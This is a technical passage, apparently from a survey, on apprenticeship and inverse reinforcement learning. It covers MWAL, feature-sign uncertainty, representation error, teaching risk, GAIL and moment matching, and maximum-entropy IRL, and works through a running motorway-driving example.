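3. Compute the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), and its feature expectations μ.
4. For each feature i, convert the policy's advantage over the demonstrator to a number between 0 and 1: gᵢ = ((1 − γ)(μ(i) − μE(i)) + 2)/4.
5. Multiply the weight of feature i by β to the power gᵢ, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), and return to step 2.
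6. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that draws each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

Since β is less than 1, the better the latest policy did on a feature, the more weight that feature loses. Features on which the learner does worse than the demonstrator therefore count for more when the next policy is chosen. Each round takes about as much computation as an iteration of the projection method.

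With all three demonstrators on the motorway, every round returns C. C is the best policy under equal weights, and the weights stay equal because C has the same advantage on both features.

Suppose instead that the recordings come only from A and D, so that the average demonstration is (0.55, 0.15). C is again the best policy at first, but it beats the average demonstration by only 0.15 in speed, compared with 0.55 in clearance. The weight on speed therefore rises, and once it passes three quarters, A becomes the best policy. A's advantage is 0.35 in speed and −0.05 in clearance, so the weight on speed falls and C becomes the best policy again. With T = 1,000, C is best for the first 301 rounds, after which the two alternate. The final mixture is 65% C and 35% A, with advantages of 0.22 in speed and 0.34 in clearance. With more rounds, the mixture approaches an even split, whose advantage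 on both features is 0.25, the value of the game.

The proof that the method works in general relies on a bound on regret, which is how much worse a sequence of choices does than the best fixed choice in hindsight. Zahavy and colleagues, who use the same kind of update in their work on unknown mixing times, state the classic result. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, the total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most 2√(T log k), whatever the losses are. Here the player who chooses the weights suffers the losses, and the average regret per round shrinks as T grows. The rest takes three steps:

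- If the weights were fixed at their average over all rounds, the best response to them would have an advantage of at least v*, because v* is the least that a best response can achieve.
- Responding afresh to each round's weights does at least as well on average as one response to the average weights. The policies that MWAL computes therefore have an average advantage of at least v* under the weights of their own rounds.
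- By the regret bound, no fixed weights could have made the average advantage much smaller. The mixture's worst-case advantage is therefore at least v*, minus a small error.

With enough rounds and demonstrations, then, with high probability:

V(learner) ≥ V(demonstrator) + v* − ε

The bound doesn't limit how far the learner can outperform the demonstrator. The algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to ln k / ((1 − γ)²ε²), where k is the number of features, so going from ten features to a thousand triples the number of rounds. The corresponding bound for the projection method grows at least a hundredfold.

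Researchers still use this reduction. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up a game between a reward player and a policy player, and notes that simple gradient steps keep the reward player's total regret over K rounds to the order of √K. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) puts weights on whole candidate reward functions instead of on features. A candidate loses weight when the demonstration is suboptimal under it and gains weight when the learner's answer is suboptimal under it. MWAL's rule has the same effect, because the learner's advantage over the demonstrator equals the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum minus the learner's shortfall. In both methods, a reward under which the demonstrator does poorly loses influence but is not ruled out.

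### When the signs are unknown

A designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negation. Non-negative weights on the two can then represent a positive or negative weight on the original feature. Syed and Schapire observe that doing this for every feature forces v* to zero and makes MWAL mimic the demonstrator.

A policy that accumulates more of a feature than the demonstrator does worse on the feature's negation by the same amount, and one that accumulates less does worse on the feature itself. A policy's worst-case advantage is therefore minus its largest absolute difference from the demonstrator on any feature, which is zero if it matches the demonstrator on all of them and negative otherwise. On the motorway, C's advantages become 0.3, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, so its worst case falls from 0.3 to −0.3. Only policies at (0.4, 0.4) reach zero.

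A single uncertain sign is enough to bring v* to zero. In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, Syed (2010) proves that an optimal policy for the game must then match the demonstrator on that feature, though it can still improve on the others. Suppose speed is known to be good but clearance could be good or bad. Half A and half C gives a speed of 0.8 and a clearance of 0.4, which is twice the speed of the average demonstration with the same clearance. This policy never does worse than the average demonstration, and it does better whenever speed has any weight. But v* is still zero, because all the weight might be on clearance, so the game ranks the policy no higher than the average demonstration. A value of zero means that no policy is guaranteed to gain under every possible reward, but a policy may still gain under some rewards without losing under any.

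When no sign is known, even the risk-free gain disappears for every method. Suppose a learner's policy has feature expectations that differ from the demonstrator's by a vector d, and that both w and −w are possible weights. The policy's advantage over the demonstrator is w·d under one and −w·d under the other, so unless w·d is zero, it loses under one exactly what it gains under the other. If such opposite pairs exist for every feature, no nonzero d has w·d = 0 for all of them, so every policy that fails to match the demonstrator's feature expectations does worse than the demonstrator under some possible reward.

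The argument holds however the learner computes its policy, and whether it sees whole trajectories or only their feature totals, so a better algorithm or more recordings of the same drivers would not help. The argument does require that the same recordings could have arisen under both w and −w, so it assumes nothing about whether the demonstrators were trying to do well.

The result concerns the worst case, but a learner may reasonably care about expected performance instead. Suppose there is a 90% chance that speed and clearance are both good, with weights (0.5, 0.5), and a 10% chance that the cars belong to the funeral procession, with weights (−0.5, −0.5). C gains 0.3 in the first case and loses 0.3 in the second, so its expected advantage is 0.24. A learner willing to act on those odds should choose C, although it has no guarantee.

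If the learner assumes that demonstrators mostly do well, the demonstrations can also favour w over −w, but this assumption can mislead it. The average of A, B and D lies 40% of the way from the worst possible score to the best under ordinary weights, and 60% of the way under the procession's weights, so the learner would favour the procession's weights. Without D's recordings, the percentages are reversed and the learner would favour the ordinary weights. The inference therefore depends on how good the demonstrators are, which the learner may not know.

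Syed treats the number of features as a rough measure of how little the designer knows about the reward. If there is only one feature and its sign is correct, the learner can maximize it by ordinary planning, without a demonstrator. But the learner knows essentially nothing about the reward, and has to imitate the demonstrator, if the features are an indicator for every state and the negation of each indicator.

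### A fast driver and a bad one

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with the projection method in a driving simulator modelled on Abbeel and Ng's. They used three features, all signed so that a higher value is better. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise, and the speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds. One demonstrator drove at top speed without caring about collisions. The other drove as slowly as possible and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

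| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

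The projection method reproduced both drivers, including their collision rates. MWAL improved on both, but only the improvement on the bad driver follows from a positive v*. The fast driver was already at top speed and never left the road, so no policy could beat it on those two features, and v* was therefore zero. The theorem guaranteed only that the learner would roughly match the fast driver. MWAL did better because it never reduces a feature's weight to exactly zero, so the best policy at each step avoids any collision it can avoid without doing worse on the other features. Syed explains that MWAL did not slow down to avoid the remaining collisions because all the weight might be on speed.

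The experiment illustrates the theory well, but it is a small test, and Syed and Schapire report only one figure per measure, with no spread. MWAL's driving also counts as better by the same judgement that set the signs of the features. Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver hit cars too, but on purpose, and the learner was meant to copy that style. A learner told that collisions are bad would treat them as mistakes and correct the behaviour it was supposed to learn. If a sign is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and MWAL will push the feature in the wrong direction wherever it can.

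### One linear program instead of many rounds

A year later, Syed, Bowling and Schapire solved the game directly with a linear program. Its variables are the entries of the occupancy measure, one for each state and action, instead of one probability for each deterministic policy. Its constraints require that the discounted visits to each state equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted visits that lead into it. Every set of non-negative numbers that satisfies these constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy. The program maximizes one further variable, B, which cannot exceed the learner's advantage on any feature. At the solution, B equals v*, and the resulting policy randomizes over actions in each state, so the learner does not have to draw a policy at the start of the episode.

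Syed and colleagues timed both methods on gridworlds like Abbeel and Ng's, measuring how long each took to reach 95% of an optimal demonstrator's value. On a 48 by 48 grid with a feature for every cell, the faster of two standard versions of MWAL took 1,402 seconds and the linear program took 11. On a 256 by 256 grid with 64 features, the times were 1,470 and 589 seconds, respectively.

With flawed demonstrators, the slower method found better policies. Syed and colleagues built three drivers, each of them optimal on one feature and mediocre on the other two, and scored the learners under 10,000 random sets of weights:

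| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's average value | Linear program | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

MWAL improves on the demonstrators by 19% to 39%, and the linear program does so by 7% to 15%. The random weights cannot have summed to one. If they had, the averages could not have exceeded 6.7, because the discounted totals for the three features are at most 10, 5 and 5. The comparison within each row is still meaningful, but it is narrower than 10,000 draws would make it seem. Value is linear in the weights, so averaging over random weights gives the same result as scoring each policy once under the average weights, which here are about equal across the three features.

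The guarantee covers none of these gains. Each demonstrator was already the best possible on one feature, so v* was zero, and when all the weight was on that feature, both learners scored exactly what the demonstrator did. Any policy at least as good as the demonstrator on every feature, including the demonstrator's own, solves the linear program, and nothing in the program favors the better ones. Syed suspects that MWAL does better because multiplicative weights has a stronger property, which he proves under certain technical conditions, of maximizing the smallest advantage first, then the next smallest, and so on.

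### What the demonstrations still contribute

MWAL also runs without a demonstrator if μE is set to zero. The learner then maximizes its smallest feature total, which gives the best guaranteed value over all allowed weights. In the simulator it drove at medium speed without collisions, as it had after training on the bad demonstrator's data. On the motorway it would choose C, as it does with recordings of A, B and D.

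The demonstrations affect the result when the demonstrator favours one feature. With recordings from A and D, who together score higher on speed than on clearance, the game's solution was half A and half C instead of C alone. If only speed matters, this mixture beats the demonstrations by 0.25, while C beats them by 0.15. With equal weights, C scores 0.7 and the mixture scores 0.6. The demonstrations move the learner towards the demonstrator's balance between speed and clearance, which helps if that balance reflects what matters.

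Without such a reference point, the balance depends on the units of the features. Syed asks whether a car would drive faster if someone measured its speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour, and shows that such changes can alter the solution of a game. In the simulator, both safety features had a maximum of 1/2, no higher than the speed feature's minimum, so any collision lowered the learner's worst case. If the safety features had run from 0 to 1, a careful driver at medium speed would have had a worst case of 3/4. A driver at top speed who stayed on the road and was in contact with other cars less than a quarter of the time would have had a worst case above 3/4. With no demonstrator, the learner would then have preferred to drive fast and crash sometimes.

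If the recordings are of A alone, the result no longer depends on the units. No policy that is as fast as A leaves more room, so the game returns A however the designer scales speed and clearance. The demonstrator therefore sets the trade-off between features when no policy can beat them on every feature at once. If the demonstrator is bad at everything, the trade-off depends on the designer's units.

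Demonstrations can also show the learner how the environment works. So far we have assumed that the learner knows the transition probabilities or has a simulator. When it has neither, Syed and Schapire propose estimating the probabilities from the demonstrator's trajectories and using the estimates only for state-action pairs that the demonstrator visited often. In the learner's model, every other action leads to a "dead state" with no exit. They sketch a proof that, with enough trajectories, this adds only a small error to the guarantee. A learner that plans in such a model can still beat its demonstrator, but only by recombining actions that the demonstrator often took in the same states.

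## When the features miss part of the reward, or cover everything

The guarantees so far assume that the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the listed features. If the designer leaves out a feature that affects the reward, a learner can match the demonstrator on every listed feature and still score much worse, or much better. A longer list reduces that risk, and at the extreme a designer can list one feature for every combination of state and action. But each extra feature also requires a matching learner to resemble its demonstrator in one more respect.

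### The error from an incomplete list

Suppose the true reward is R(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part that the features miss. The representation error, written ‖e‖∞, is the largest size of e(s) in any state, for the weights that make it as small as possible. The value of a policy is then

V(π) = w·μ(π) + E[Σₜ γᵗ e(sₜ)]

The powers of γ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the last term lies between −‖e‖∞/(1 − γ) and ‖e‖∞/(1 − γ). For a learner that matches the listed features to within ε, it follows that

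|V(learner) − V(demonstrator)| ≤ ε + 2‖e‖∞/(1 − γ)

The factor of 2 covers the case where the demonstrator spends all its time in the states with the highest e(s) and the learner in those with the lowest, or the reverse. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.05 per step, the extra term is 10, where total reward ranges from 0 to 100. More demonstrations and more iterations reduce ε but not this term.

The bound is often pessimistic. Adding a constant to the reward in every state changes all policies' values equally, so only the range of e(s) matters, and the extra term is at most (max e − min e)/(1 − γ). If the learner visits much the same states as the demonstrator, most of the error also cancels in the difference between their values.

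This bound agrees with Abbeel and Ng's remark that their guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error, and it gives the constant of proportionality. Applying the same step to Syed and Schapire's guarantee, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one, gives a learner's value of at least V(demonstrator) + v* − ε − 2‖e‖∞/(1 − γ). A positive v* can offset a small representation error, but a learner that only matches the demonstrator's feature expectations has no such margin.

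### A smooth ride

Suppose the passengers on the motorway also care about how smooth the ride is, but the designer forgot to list it. A and B drive steadily. C keeps its speed and distance only by constantly swerving and braking. The last two columns give the scores when smoothness is good, with weights (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and when it is bad, with weights (0.25, 0.25, −0.5). It might be bad for a film crew shooting a car chase, for example.

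| Policy | Speed | Clearance | Smoothness | Score, smoothness good | Score, smoothness bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrator) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| B (demonstrator) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| D (demonstrator) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Equal mix of A, B and D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 40% C, 60% D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

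When started from D, the projection method ends with the mix of C and D. This mix scores 0.28 less than the demonstrations when smoothness is good and 0.28 more when it is bad, even though it matches them exactly on speed and clearance, which would guarantee an equal score under the original theorem. The first result breaks the floor and the second breaks the ceiling, although nothing in the training aimed at an improvement. When started from A, the same method ends with the equal mix of A, B and D and scores the same as the demonstrations. The score therefore depends on the starting policy, which made no difference to it before.

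If smoothness can take any value from 0 to 1 at every speed and clearance, the missing part of the reward has a range of 0.5. Scores in this example are already multiplied by 1 − γ, so the bound on the difference is also 0.5. The actual difference is a little over half of that.

Knowing the signs of speed and clearance doesn't help with a feature that nobody listed. MWAL would choose C, which has a guaranteed advantage of 0.3 if the listed features cover the reward. But if smoothness, which wasn't listed, is good, C scores 0.25 less than the demonstrations.

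Suppose the designer adds smoothness to the feature list. Mixtures of the four drivers that match the demonstrations on speed and clearance range in smoothness from 0.24 to 0.8, and only the equal mix of A, B and D reaches 0.8. A learner that also matches smoothness therefore has to reproduce the demonstrators' mix, and the floor and the ceiling both hold again, at 0.60 or at −0.20.

A learner that knows all three signs can still improve on the demonstrations, but by less. C is no longer safe, because it gives the roughest ride. The best mixture follows A and B 11 times in 24 each, and C the other two times. It beats the demonstrations by about 0.12 on each of the three features, and so by the same amount under any allowed weights. With two features, v* was 0.30, but the smaller figure is more useful here because the guarantee of 0.30 was false. Adding a feature can never raise v*, since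 the learner then has to do well on one more feature in the worst case.

### A learner that sees less than its teacher

The demonstrator may know the relevant features while the learner cannot perceive them. For example, a human driver responds to other drivers' intentions, while a car learning from that driver has only distance sensors and cameras. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) model this in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* by giving the teacher the true features φ(s) and the learner only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix they call the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A drops some of the features.

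They define the teaching risk as

ρ = max of w·v over all v with Av = 0 and length at most 1

where w is the true weight vector, scaled to length 1. A vector v with Av = 0 is a change in feature expectations that the learner cannot see, and ρ measures how much the worst such change matters for the true reward. It is 0 if the reward doesn't depend on anything hidden, and 1 if it depends only on what is hidden. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in its own view, then

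|V(teacher) − V(learner)| ≤ ρ · ‖μ(teacher) − μ(learner)‖

On the motorway with smoothness hidden, ρ is 0.82. The demonstrations and the mix of C and D differ by 0.56 in smoothness. Converted back to the original weights, the bound is 0.28, which equals the actual difference in reward. The bound is exact here because the two policies differ only in smoothness, the hidden part of the reward.

The learner's policy isn't known in advance, so Haug and colleagues' main theorem replaces the distance between the two policies with the diameter of the achievable set, which is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. It also adds a term for imperfect matching, ε divided by the smallest factor by which A stretches a direction that it does not hide. With perfect matching in the motorway example, this bound is 0.59. Like Abbeel and Ng's derivation, it bounds an absolute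 difference, so when the teaching risk is low, the learner again can do neither much worse nor much better than the demonstrator.

In a small example, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner perceives only whether it is in the middle one. The optimal teacher heads for the right-hand end and alternates between the two best cells. A learner that heads for the left-hand end and alternates between the two worst cells spends just as much time in the middle, so it matches its teacher perfectly but earns the lowest possible score. The teaching risk is 1, because the one cell the learner can see has a reward of zero. A teacher who alternates between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour earns less than the optimal teacher. The only other deterministic policy that matches this teacher alternates between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour,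 which scores much better than alternating between the two worst cells. The weaker demonstrator is therefore the better teacher if the learner might choose the worst matching policy.

Haug and colleagues also prove that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal policy looks suboptimal to the learner under every reward it can express. The proof assumes that the achievable set has a smooth boundary, but in a finite decision process the set has corners, and the claim can fail there. For example, Driver A is optimal (tied with B) when smooth driving is good, and also looks optimal to a learner that sees only speed and clearance and believes only speed matters.

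Haug and colleagues ran their experiments in gridworlds like Abbeel and Ng's, with 20 by 20 cells grouped into blocks of four, which gives 100 true features. They gave learners random worldviews with between 1 and 100 dimensions, testing five worldviews for each number of dimensions, and had each learner match an optimal teacher by the projection method. The learners' performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, as the theory predicts. Performance was also often high and stable at fairly large risks, so the bound is much too cautious as a forecast. Learners with a high risk did better when γ was larger. Haug and colleagues explain that with little discounting, a learner only needs to know where one rewarding state is, even a distant one.

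The proposed remedy is to teach features as well as behaviour, for instance by installing another sensor. In each round, the teacher adds whichever available feature reduces the teaching risk most, and the learner trains again. Over 100 random gridworlds with 70 teachable features each, this method clearly outperformed adding features at random. It did slightly worse than simulating the learner's training with every candidate feature and picking the best, but simulation takes far longer and requires knowing the learner's algorithm. Both methods require the teacher to know the true weights. If the teacher could add any feature, it could add the reward itself and finish in one round.

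### One feature for every state and action

A designer worried about leaving out part of the reward can give each state-action pair its own feature, which equals 1 when the learner takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. The feature expectations are then the occupancy measure, and any reward that depends only on the state and action is a weighted sum of the features, so the representation error is zero.

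In *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2022) let each weight be anything from −1 to 1 and prove that the learner's largest possible shortfall is then the sum of the absolute differences between its feature expectations and the demonstrator's. With one feature per pair, that sum is zero only if the two occupancy measures are identical. The learner must then choose each action with the same probability as the demonstrator in every state the demonstrator visits, because dividing a pair's occupancy by the total for its state gives the probability of the action in that state.

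A policy's value depends only on its occupancy measure, so the learner then has the same value as the demonstrator under every reward function, including those that cannot be written as a short weighted sum. Neither the floor nor the ceiling now depends on the linear reward assumption. In the motorway example, the mix of C and D no longer matches the average demonstration, and the learner cannot do better or worse than the demonstrator by luck.

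Kamoutsi and colleagues describe the goal of apprenticeship learning as a policy that "achieves or even surpasses" the demonstrator's performance. Their objective cannot target better performance than the demonstrator's, because for every weight vector it allows, it also allows the opposite one. But they assume the demonstrator is nearly optimal, so a policy could surpass it only slightly.

### Discriminators and moments

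In a large environment, nobody can count visits to every state-action pair, and most pairs never appear in the demonstrations. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, replaces the counts with a neural network called the discriminator. Training pushes the discriminator's output towards 1 for state-action pairs from the demonstrations and towards 0 for pairs from the learner's own runs. The learner then trains on a reward that increases with this output, and the two kinds of training alternate.

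If the demonstrator visits a state-action pair with frequency p and the learner visits it with frequency q, the usual training loss is lowest when the discriminator outputs p/(p + q). A pair that the learner visits three times as often as the demonstrator gets an output of 1/4 and so a low reward, which trains the learner to visit it less. A pair that the learner visits too rarely gets a high reward. The rewards stop favoring some pairs over others when the output is 1/2 everywhere, which happens only when the two occupancy measures agree. GAIL has no list of features, but a sufficiently flexible discriminator has the same effect as a list that includes everything.

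Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, put GAIL and many other methods into one framework. A moment, in their usage, is the expected total of some function of state and action, so feature expectations are the moments of the features. One player chooses a policy, and the other chooses a function f from some class to make the learner's average of f per step differ as much as possible from the demonstrator's. Suppose the learner keeps this difference below ε for every f in the class. If the class covers the true reward (after halving it, a scaling they use), then over an episode of T steps

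V(demonstrator) − V(learner) ≤ 2Tε

Swamy and colleagues state this as a limit on how far the learner falls short. But they also assume that the class contains −f whenever it contains f, so the same derivation with −f shows that the learner cannot be more than 2Tε better either. This is the two-sided bound of 2004, with a richer class of functions replacing the weighted sums.

The framework has two other versions, in which the learner compares estimates of the total future reward after each action.

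| What the learner matches | Needs practice in the environment | Needs to question the demonstrator | Shortfall grows at most with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at each step | Yes | No | εT |
| Future totals, in states from the recordings | No | No | εT² |
| Future totals, in states the learner reaches | Yes | Yes | εHT |

H limits how much reward a single wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over afterwards, so it is small where mistakes are easy to repair. The T² in the middle row reflects compounding errors, the same drift that affects direct copying of actions. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound on the shortfall is 20 in the top row and 20,000 in the middle row, which is ten times the largest possible difference between two policies. Swamy and colleagues construct examples in which the middle row's shortfall does grow like T², so the T² is not the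 result of a loose proof.

### What newer guarantees require

Covering every reward takes more demonstrations. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) analyses a learner with a class 𝓡 of candidate rewards that contains the true reward, and a class of candidate environment models that contains the true model. In each round the learner runs its current policy and records the results. It then shifts its candidate reward towards one that scores the demonstrations higher than its own runs. Among the models that fit its records well, it picks the model and policy with the highest predicted score under that reward. At the end it returns an equal mix of the policies from all rounds.

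This learner needs a number of demonstrations that grows with σ² log|𝓡| / ε² to come within ε of the demonstrator's value, where σ² is the variance of the demonstrator's total reward across episodes. Li and colleagues also prove that some problems require on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations from any method. The learner can find out how the environment works through practice, but practice cannot replace information about what the demonstrator achieves.

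The length of the feature list affects the sufficient number of demonstrations through the factor log|𝓡|. If the designer can narrow the reward down to ten candidates, the logarithm is 2.3. If each of 1,000 state-action pairs may or may not carry a reward, there are 2^1000 candidates, the logarithm is 693, and the sufficient number of demonstrations is about 300 times as large.

Li and colleagues' guarantee is a lower bound on the learner's performance. As in Syed and Schapire's game, the objective also imposes an upper bound if 𝓡 contains the negative of every candidate reward. Otherwise, it allows the learner to outperform the demonstrator.

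The same holds for a result from July 2026 that needs no model of the environment. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, assume only that the learner's class of functions contains the demonstrator's value function, which gives the total future reward after each action if the demonstrator carries on from there. The learner can also query what the demonstrator would do in any state it reaches. Their algorithm, OVI, turns the bottom row of the table above into a practical procedure. It fixes the policy one step at a time, starting with the first, so the states it will face at each step are already determined. The learner's value is at most ε below the demonstrator's after a number of queries that depends on the logarithm of the size of the class, not on the number of states.

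This learner does not have to visit the same states as the demonstrator. In the easiest case, the class contains only the true value function, and the learner can take the action with the highest value in every state. By a standard result, it then does at least as well as the demonstrator, and better if the demonstrator sometimes chose badly in the states the learner reaches. If the class is broad and includes functions that rank the actions in the opposite order, the learner's safest course is to copy the demonstrator.

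Viano and colleagues prove that both of their assumptions are needed. If the learner has only recordings and can't ask questions, the number of demonstrations must in general grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the demonstrator's policy. Even if the learner can ask questions, it is not enough for the class to contain the true reward instead of the value function. A complete feature list therefore guarantees little to a learner that knows nothing about the consequences of its actions. Abbeel and Ng could rely on the reward's features because they gave the learner a model or simulator, and Li and colleagues assume a class of models that contains the right one.

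In simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues trained learners with networks narrower than the demonstrator's, which had a width of 64. The aim was to match the demonstrator's score, which was scaled to 1. Over 50 random seeds, OVI scored higher than behaviour cloning, a method that makes the same kind of queries but copies the answers, and a value-based method restricted to recordings. Its lead was largest for the smallest networks, which had the least capacity to reproduce everything the demonstrator did.

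### Prior beliefs about the cost

If the class of rewards is so broad that the learner can only copy, one way out is to add a term to the objective that favours some rewards over others. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, do this with a guess at the reward. They work with costs, so lower is better, and allow any cost vector c with one entry between −1 and 1 for each state-action pair. Given a guess ĉ, their method looks for the c that minimizes

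α‖c − ĉ‖² + (the demonstrator's cost under c − the lowest possible cost under c)

and for a policy that is optimal under that c. The bracket measures how far the demonstrator is from optimal, and α sets how much the guess counts against the demonstrations. Junca and Leiva insist that the guess come from outside knowledge, such as market prices. A guess fitted to the demonstrations would only repeat what they already show.

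The main test is a shop that can stock up to 15 units and faces random demand averaging 10. Ordering a unit costs 3, holding it costs 0.5 and selling it brings in 15, and the best policy restocks to 14 units. The demonstrator acts as though ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, so it keeps too little in stock. With a guess of 4 for ordering, 2 for holding and 14 for selling, and α = 0.1, the learned policy matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two units. The learner clearly outdid its demonstrator. The natural explanation is the guess, which was wrong on every figure but much closer than the demonstrator on holding costs.

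Another run makes that explanation less certain. Junca and Leiva set the guess equal to the true cost, varied α from 0 to 0.5, and report that the learned policy beat the demonstrator at every value they tested. With α = 0, the guess has no influence. The allowed costs then include the negative of each allowed cost, and the exact solution is the demonstrator's own occupancy measure. If the learned policy also beat the demonstrator at α = 0, the gain must have come from the algorithm, which reaches only approximate solutions from random starting points.

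Junca and Leiva also compare their broad set of costs with the convex hull of a few basis costs, the kind of set that Syed and Schapire use. In the shop, the basis costs are those of ordering, holding and selling, the last of which is negative. The comparison sets α = 0 for both sets, so it doesn't test the effect of prior beliefs. The weights settled faster with the hull. The policies cost about the same for small shops, but the broad set did better for larger ones. Junca and Leiva suggest that the hull may be too rigid for an algorithm with so much random noise.

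This isn't evidence that short feature lists miss something, because the true cost in the shop is a combination of the three basis costs. The demonstrator was also optimal, so neither set could have produced a better policy. The difference that matters for outperforming a flawed demonstrator is that v* can be positive with the hull, because the hull fixes the signs of the three costs, but not with the broad set when α = 0.

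On a gridworld with obstacles, the method received a guess that marked a random half of the obstacles and half of the goals. Moderate values of α produced cost vectors closer to the true ones, but the policies at the smaller values of α closely resembled the one learned with no guess, so a better estimate of the reward did not automatically improve behaviour.

### Rewarding novelty

Zhao and colleagues also start from a matching objective, and add a bonus for exploring. They train a model on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. A transition's novelty is the model's prediction error, which tends to be large where the demonstrator never went. The learner minimizes its largest possible shortfall over a class of rewards, minus λ times its total novelty.

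Their class contains the reverse of every reward, so with λ = 0 the demonstrator's policy would be optimal. When λ is above zero, copying the demonstrator still has a shortfall of zero and earns the demonstrator's own novelty. The best policy must do at least as well on the combined objective, so its shortfall is at most λ times the novelty it gains over the demonstrator. Because the class includes reversed rewards, this bound limits how far the policy's value can be above or below the demonstrator's. The novelty term raises the upper limit and lowers the lower limit by the same amount, and the objective doesn't determine whether the learner does better or worse than the demonstrator.

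In the experiments it mostly ended up above. Zhao and colleagues used six Atari games and gave the learner a tenth of the recording of a single life. The demonstrator was an agent trained on the true score. They also tested versions of the method with parts removed:

| Rewards the learner receives | Average score relative to the demonstrator | Games in which it beats the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
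| Imitation only | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Imitation and exploration bonus | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Novelty only | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| Imitation and novelty | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Novelty and exploration bonus | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| All three | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

Every version with the novelty reward averages at least 3.5 times the demonstrator's score, and neither version without it reaches the demonstrator's level. The imitation reward makes much less difference. Adding it to novelty alone lowers the average, while adding it to novelty and the exploration bonus raises the average from 4.71 to 5.33. That gain may be noise, because the game Qbert contributes most to the average, and its standard deviation across ten runs is larger than its mean. The learner without the imitation reward still uses the recording, mainly to identify what is no longer new.

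Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method assumes a task "aligned with the concept of seeking novelty or curiosity", and they attribute its smaller gains on the MuJoCo tasks to weaker alignment with that concept. Their theorem bounds how quickly a version of the algorithm approaches the best value of the combined objective, but not its true score. They note that the analysis does not directly apply to the version they tested.

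Atari games suit a learner that seeks novelty, because a player who survives and advances usually sees new screens, while one who dies goes back to the beginning. On a motorway where only A, B and D have been recorded, driving like C and driving into the crash barrier would both be novel, so novelty alone would not distinguish them.

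## Learning a reward and optimizing it: maximum entropy, T-REX and D-REX

A learner that knew what the drivers wanted could tell driving like C from driving into the crash barrier. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what they wanted from the recordings, in the form of a reward function. The learner can then look for the policy that scores best under that reward, even if no demonstrator ever drove that way.

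Optimizing a learned reward gives up the protection that feature matching offers, because the result depends on having the right weights. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that matching features does not uniquely identify the weights, and that features "inevitably miss factors the expert cared about".

### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many different mixtures of policies can match the same feature totals, as the projection method's two runs on the motorway did. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrators' average features, the learner takes the most spread-out one, so that it favours no path more than the matching requires. If every action has a certain outcome, this distribution is

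P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z

where ζ is a path, f(ζ) is its vector of feature totals, θ is a vector of learned weights, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal learned reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. For actions with random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

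The learner chooses θ to make the recorded paths as probable as possible. The direction of steepest improvement is the demonstrators' average features minus the learner's own, the same difference the projection method uses to set its weights. The learner raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrators accumulate more of than it does, and it stops when the two averages agree. The two-sided bound then applies to its random choice of paths.

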